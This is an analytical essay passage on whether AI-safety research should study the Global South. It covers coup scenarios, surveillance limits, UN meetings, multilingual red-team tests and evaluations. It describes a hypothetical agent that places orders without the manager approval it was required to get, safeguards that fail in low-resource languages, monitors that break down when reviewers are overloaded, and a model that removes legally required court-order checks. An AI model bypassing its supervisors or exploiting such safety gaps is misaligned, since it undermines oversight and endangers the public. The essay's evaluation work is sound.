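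Its main scenario is presented as made up and highly simplified. It begins in 2029, when an American company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Chinese competitors are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival, but his attempt fails after the council's AI systems forecast economic collapse. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The companies' executives could dictate terms to foreign governments, but they don't need to, because their systems already steer every major decision.

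The 80,000 Hours scenario has no secret police, and foreigners appear in it mainly as competitors or as people affected by American decisions. It is set in a mature democracy, yet 80,000 Hours also says that such countries almost never have coups and rarely slide all the way into dictatorship.

That choice can be defended. The historical record comes from a time when plotters needed thousands of helpers, and the argument is that AI could remove that need. A coup in Washington might also give its leaders control of the most capable AI in the world, so it could be a greater danger to humanity than a coup in Mali even if it were a thousand times less likely. On this view, researchers should concentrate on the places where companies build frontier AI, and most of the measures that 80,000 Hours suggests apply there. They include auditing models for secret loyalties, tightening security inside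 laboratories and writing contracts that stop any one group from gaining too much influence over AI.

On the other reading, nobody can learn how people seize power by studying only countries where it almost never happens. 80,000 Hours takes its examples from the history of countries that the field rarely studies. It notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other troops not to intervene. To show what unchecked rulers can do, it cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. But it says little about what governments in these countries are doing with AI today.

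Recent cases could be more useful than the old ones. One danger in the profile is a flawed command structure, in which the army trains its AI systems to obey an official instead of the law. Mali's intelligence service now has software that ignores a legal requirement because its builder asked for that. The two situations differ enormously in scale, but in both a researcher could ask who knew about the change, whether a judge or a mobile operator could have noticed it, and whether anybody inside the service objected. The answers might not apply to the Pentagon, which has more lawyers and more people watching it, but they would be better than having no cases to study.

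The two readings are compatible, because one is about where the danger is and the other is about where to learn about it. Engineers in a city that has never had a major earthquake still study buildings that collapsed in other cities. China matters to both readings, since it is a repressive state with frontier AI companies and the best data on what surveillance does. The case for studying China is therefore much stronger than the case for studying Uganda, and critics who treat the neglected countries as a single group weaken their argument.

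### Whom a promise protects

A dispute in early 2026 tested in practice whose freedom an AI company tries to protect. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and wanted to keep limits on its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The department would accept only contracts that allowed "any lawful use". It threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and later did.

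Amodei's explanation resembles the safety field's concerns about power. He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of any person's life. He considered this incompatible with democratic values. In the same paragraph, he wrote that Anthropic supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions".

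The wording of the limit is not entirely clear. A writer for Lawfare pointed out that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law, and that some kinds of it, such as filming everybody who walks up to the Pentagon's door, are legal. Anthropic also didn't always describe the people it wanted to protect in the same way. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes a company statement about "mass surveillance of Americans". A limit on domestic surveillance would cover a Nigerian student in Ohio, but a limit on surveillance of Americans might not, and neither would cover her family in Lagos.

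The company's ordinary rules are much broader. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to track "a person" without consent, compile dossiers to intimidate people, or build tools for such purposes, and it makes no distinction by nationality. The policy therefore covers repression, which has no category in frontier safety frameworks, as METR's comparison showed. Anthropic has also enforced these rules on behalf of people outside the United States, as when it banned the consultant in Mali.

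The policy also allows Anthropic to agree different limits with certain governments if it judges the safeguards adequate. Under Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, selected agencies may use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as fighting human trafficking and detecting covert influence campaigns. These purposes are reasonable, and the exception does not say that an agency may spy on whole populations. But the requirement that the work be lawful offers little protection to people outside the United States. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, Kristina Irion explains that American law authorises intercepting foreigners' communications abroad, where the constitutional limits on domestic surveillance don't apply. She concludes that the rest of the world becomes a legitimate target.

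A person in Bamako therefore has some protection from her own government's use of Claude, at least until that government switches to another model, but less from an American agency with a special contract. The general policy also protects Americans, and Anthropic was willing to lose a government customer over the issue in their case.

There is a serious argument for treating the two people differently. A government can arrest its own citizens, tax them and stop them from voting, so surveillance at home gives it more power over people than surveillance abroad. Anyone who mainly fears a dictatorship in Washington should start with domestic surveillance, because a would-be dictator has to defeat opponents at home first. Amodei's limits fit that fear well, since the ban on domestic surveillance would make detection harder and the ban on fully autonomous weapons would preserve the need for human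 soldiers.

But neither limit does much to restrict global reach, and the danger to the rest of humanity depends on that reach. A government with the power that 80,000 Hours imagines for 2035 would use it on other countries. In wars and drone strikes, states already do things to foreigners that they could not do to their own citizens. People in other countries have no vote in American elections and few rights in American courts. If the field's own scenario came true, most of the victims would be foreigners, and the promise that Anthropic fought for would not have covered them.

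## Would regional research change how catastrophes are prevented?

Defenders of the field's priorities can argue that even if a route to catastrophe runs through Uganda or Myanmar, the best place to block it may be a laboratory in San Francisco, a company that makes AI chips, or one of a few capitals. Similarly, an inspector who wants to protect a village from a poisoned river goes to the factory upstream. This argument is their best answer to the critics, and it depends on distinguishing where a danger originates, where it does harm, and where somebody can prevent it.

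| Danger | Where it originates | Where it does harm | Where somebody could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with the wrong goals | A frontier laboratory | Possibly everywhere | The laboratory, its government, the owner of the data centre |
| A safeguard that fails in Amharic | A frontier laboratory | Ethiopia, and anywhere else that someone exploits the gap | The laboratory, once someone has found the gap |
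| A security service that uses a commercial model | The state that employs it | Mostly among that state's citizens | The company that sells the model, and local courts |

The last column supports the defenders' case. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar observed that nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China.

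Regional research matters to prevention if some possible finding would lead a laboratory or a government to act differently. A finding could change a threshold (the level of danger at which a developer has to act), a test, or a rule about what people may do with a model. For example, what to test for may depend on how people use a model, just as the chemical a water inspector should look for may depend on whether villagers drink the water or only wash in it. A finding could also leave the threshold, test and rule as they are and only add another justification for them.

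### Bystanders with some leverage

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, questioned whether prevention really belongs to so few places. They noticed that most research on governing catastrophic AI risk dealt with the United States, China and Europe. When Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, advertised jobs in AI policy in 2023, it preferred specialists in the US, the EU, the UK and China. The paper meets the defenders on their own terms, because it sets aside local harms and considers only AI that could seriously damage human wellbeing across the world. It describes four ways in which countries of the Global South might influence that risk:

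- **Computing power:** a developer might train a dangerous model on a supercomputer in one of these countries, or rent space in its data centres. The country's own laws would then apply to the training.
- **Human feedback:** developers pay people to rate a model's answers and then train it to give answers like the ones they preferred. Many of the raters could be in these countries.
- **Open models:** a local group could take a powerful model that its developer has released for anyone to download, and train it further into something more dangerous.
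- **Diplomacy:** these countries could help to write international rules on AI, or weaken them.

Abungu and colleagues claim only that India, Singapore and certain coalitions could be "fairly consequential" in the long run. The first three influences depend on how the industry develops. Human feedback, for example, gives a country influence only if developers keep using it and keep hiring there. The case for diplomacy rests mainly on analogy. In climate negotiations, poorer countries argued that giving up fossil fuels would slow their growth, and in patent disputes they argued that public health should come before intellectual property. Abungu and colleagues treat both arguments as having affected the rules.

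A country's leverage from a data centre also depends on how easily the developer can go elsewhere. If India refused to host a training run, the developer might move it to another country, though this would take some time and money. A government that regulated the rating of answers could also lose that work to another country or to AI systems. Open models are different, because no other government can easily police what a group in Bangalore does on its own computers.

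Only a few countries also have these means of influence. Singapore is richer than most of Europe and is part of the Global South only by a generous definition. India and Brazil have large economies and technology industries. Mali and Ethiopia have little to offer or withhold except a vote in international negotiations. The paper is therefore a better argument for studying a few middle powers than for studying all the places the field has neglected.

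The paper opens, however, by quoting Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who write that global AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology. If they are right, every country matters, even one like Mali whose government has no bargaining power, because a developer or a criminal could move there to escape rules elsewhere. But moving would help them only if they could do something dangerous from there. A country without reliable electricity is a poor place to train a frontier model, though it might be a good place to register a company that rents computers abroad. Finding out which countries could be used this way would take research that the field rarely does, and it could lead to a rule about where cloud companies must check their customers more carefully.

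### Geneva and Bridgetown

Two United Nations meetings in 2026 tested diplomacy. The first was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The event's official page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists delegations from 163 countries. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Many governments had therefore had almost no chance to use any influence they had.

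The meeting adopted no rules for frontier models. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first two are that AI holds great promise if countries weigh it against the risks and build the capacity to use it, and that deep divides in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits. The other two are that human rights, and children's safety above all, need protection throughout a system's life, and that nobody can govern AI alone.

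That was much less than some people had wanted. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested that the Dialogue aim for a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. Two months after Geneva, Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who had led the safety discussions there, were still asking for something similar. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they called for independent tests against agreed thresholds before any new system is released. They also wanted a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, to pay for poorer countries to attend.

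The delegations did share a wish for access to the technology. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) found that this access, along with the ability to set conditions on it, was the recurring theme of their statements. It found very little on where countries could deal with AI as a danger to peace or security. In 2023, Abungu and colleagues had already asked what would happen if poorer countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. Wanting access is reasonable for a country with few computers. But a coalition that bargains mainly for access might resist limits on frontier models, or it might support them in exchange for help with its own hospitals and schools. A negotiator in Washington or Brussels would need to know which, and couldn't learn that from a survey of laboratories.

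The second meeting was the Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that officials planned no negotiated outcome and would not discuss military uses. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the proposed framework for managing AI risk, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions.

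At the summit's close, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing the framework, which would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that can't afford to implement the measures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted governments to develop it within a year. The summit also issued a Call to Action that urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips that several countries could share, but none of these proposals is binding.

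Bridgetown supports Abungu and colleagues' argument better than Geneva does, because a small island state helped put the control of frontier AI on the UN's agenda. It is still hard to say how much difference Barbados made. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the summit took up, came from Norway and Finland, and 32 states and the European Commission had already signed it. France, too, had drawn India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea into AI talks that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. These countries' influence will be easier to judge once there is a text and the United States and China have said whether they accept it.

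AI companies themselves have weakened the argument that prevention can be left to laboratories. Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that in September the heads of major AI firms appealed to the UN to regulate what they were building. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Their appeal makes governments more important, though it doesn't make them all equally important.

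Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants countries that buy AI systems to have some of the power to prevent catastrophes. She agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch", required as a condition of sale, to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. The switch could stop a faulty system in the country's own hospitals or tax office, but not an agent attacking a Barbadian bank from a data centre in Virginia. Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse the condition and lose very little. President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly proposed that companies should have to accept certain safety principles to enter a market. Such conditions would be harder to refuse if the European Union set them, or if the Caribbean and African states set them together.

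### Misaligned models

The defenders' answer works best for misalignment. Ireri and colleagues concluded that African settings are more likely to expose universal failures, through distribution shift, than to create distinct ones. They did not test models in African workplaces, but their judgement is plausible because a model's goals come from its training, which happens in a laboratory.

If they are right, Africa does not need a separate alignment research programme. An engineer in San Francisco who found a reliable way to stop models from deceiving people would protect Nairobi as well. Regional research would not change the threshold either, because a model that tries to escape human control becomes dangerous at the same point wherever it runs.

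Regional research could change the tests, however. Suppose a laboratory tests an AI agent that orders medicine for a hospital and needs a manager's approval before it spends money. In the test, the manager always answers within a minute, and the agent waits. In a clinic where the power fails every afternoon, the approval may not arrive for six hours while the stock of insulin runs down. If the agent then finds a way to place the order without approval, it has shown that it will bypass its supervisors in some conditions, which the original test missed. The same agent might do the same in Frankfurt during a cyberattack, when the consequences could be much worse.

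Ireri and colleagues describe propensity evaluations, which examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice, and control evaluations, which examine whether safety measures hold even if the model works against them. Both would fit this case. Control evaluations are especially sensitive to local conditions, because many safety measures depend on a person who reads the alerts. A measure that works with three reviewers on duty may fail with one nurse who is also treating patients.

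Laboratories can simulate a power cut without sending anyone to Rwanda, and most such tests should probably be simulations. But somebody has to think of the power cut first. Someone who has worked in the clinic could also name problems that an engineer would be unlikely to guess, such as three nurses sharing one login or a patient record that mixes two languages. Ireri and colleagues recommend testing in tiers and sharing methods and results, which would keep the cost down. A few specialists with this experience could supply conditions for tests that laboratories run everywhere, a modest addition that would leave most alignment research unchanged.

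### Safeguards in other languages

Regional research has a much bigger role in testing whether safeguards work across languages. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise in which government bodies from several countries, including Japan, Kenya and the UK, tested two openly available models. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu, and covered harms such as breaches of privacy and help with violent crime. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The AI systems that graded the answers were also more reliable in some languages than in others, so people still had to check their work.

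This was useful evidence that a good result in English does not guarantee one in other languages, but it covered only two models and ten languages, which did not include Amharic or Tigrinya. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief that, according to allAfrica, also found that models still perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. The panel recommended that countries test systems in their own languages.

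Weaker safeguards in these languages can also endanger people who don't speak them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests in English and 90 percent in Amharic. A dangerous request in Amharic is then ten times as likely to succeed, and the person making it could be outside Ethiopia. If 98 percent of these requests are in English and the rest are in Amharic, the average refusal rate is 98.8 percent, so close to the English figure that a developer who reported only the average would hide the gap.

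This danger originates in a laboratory and is easiest to fix there, but it could do harm anywhere, and the people most likely to discover it are elsewhere. The laboratory could translate every request into English and screen the translation, but a filter relying on the Tigrinya translation that turned smallpox into syphilis would look for the wrong disease. The model may also give worse answers in Tigrinya, which could make some of them less useful to a criminal, but only someone who knows both the language and the subject can tell how much less useful they are.

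Regional research would change how developers test models, and probably their rules for releasing them. A developer could decide, for example, to release a model only if its safeguards pass tests in the weakest language it supports, and to stop offering the model in languages that nobody has tested. People who speak those languages would then lose a tool that might help them. The threshold for severe harm could stay the same, because a weapon that kills thousands of people is equally bad whatever language its maker used.

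Much of this work doesn't require a frontier laboratory or even a large institute in every country. In eTrade for all, Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, calls the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides in AI. eTrade for all also reports that developing countries need help with evaluations, standards for what governments buy, and systems for reporting incidents. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to incidents, while low-income countries have six. Better tests in San Francisco would reduce the number of failures that reach Addis Ababa, but someone there still has to notice the ones that do and tell the developer.

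### Governments as customers

A company that sells a model can try to prevent its use for repression through its rules for users, its checks on customers and its decisions about whom to sell to. Local knowledge would help least with the general rules. Anthropic already forbids customers to compile dossiers to intimidate people, and a specialist in Malian politics would probably not improve that rule.

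A regional specialist could make it much more likely that someone notices a violation. A reader who doesn't know what Chinese officials mean by "stability maintenance" would see nothing wrong with a request for a report on it. An engineer in California could easily mistake the removal of the court-order check in Mali for a routine software change, while someone who knew Malian law would recognise the violation at once. A company could use that knowledge to test its model by asking it to remove legally required checks from government databases in twenty countries and measuring how often it agrees.

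Customer checks depend even more on local knowledge. Suppose a small software firm asks an AI company for access to a model to sort complaints from the public. The firm's registration and bank account are in order, but a journalist in the capital knows that its only client is a police unit that arrests people who complain. With a contact like her, the AI company could refuse the firm or ask for more evidence. It could also avoid refusing legitimate users, such as a lawyer who gathers the names of officers accused of torture. An automated system may not distinguish the lawyer from an officer who gathers the names of protesters, and a ban on the whole country would block them both.

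Decisions about sales are harder. A company might sell to a health ministry and refuse the interior ministry, but in some states the police can get the health ministry's records just by asking. There, the company could insist on keeping the data separate, or on a right to end the contract if the police gain access. These would be real changes to a sales rule and would have to differ from country to country.

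It is unclear how much repression this would prevent. Mali's intelligence service switched to other models, so one company's stricter checks may delay a government by only a few weeks unless other companies adopt them too. Even then, companies can't withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded.

The effect on global catastrophe is smaller still, because a great power with its own AI industry does not need to buy AI from companies in San Francisco. Research on Chinese policing might give the American government another reason to restrict sales of advanced chips, but a government that feared China's military would have reason to restrict them anyway, and the research would change only the justification.

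The court-order test could still matter for the danger the safety field fears most, that a group will use AI to take power in a country with frontier laboratories. A model that helps a consultant in Bamako bypass a judge may also help an official in Washington do the same. A laboratory could have thought of such a test without hearing about Mali, but it has little reason to look for one if its safety framework leaves out repression.
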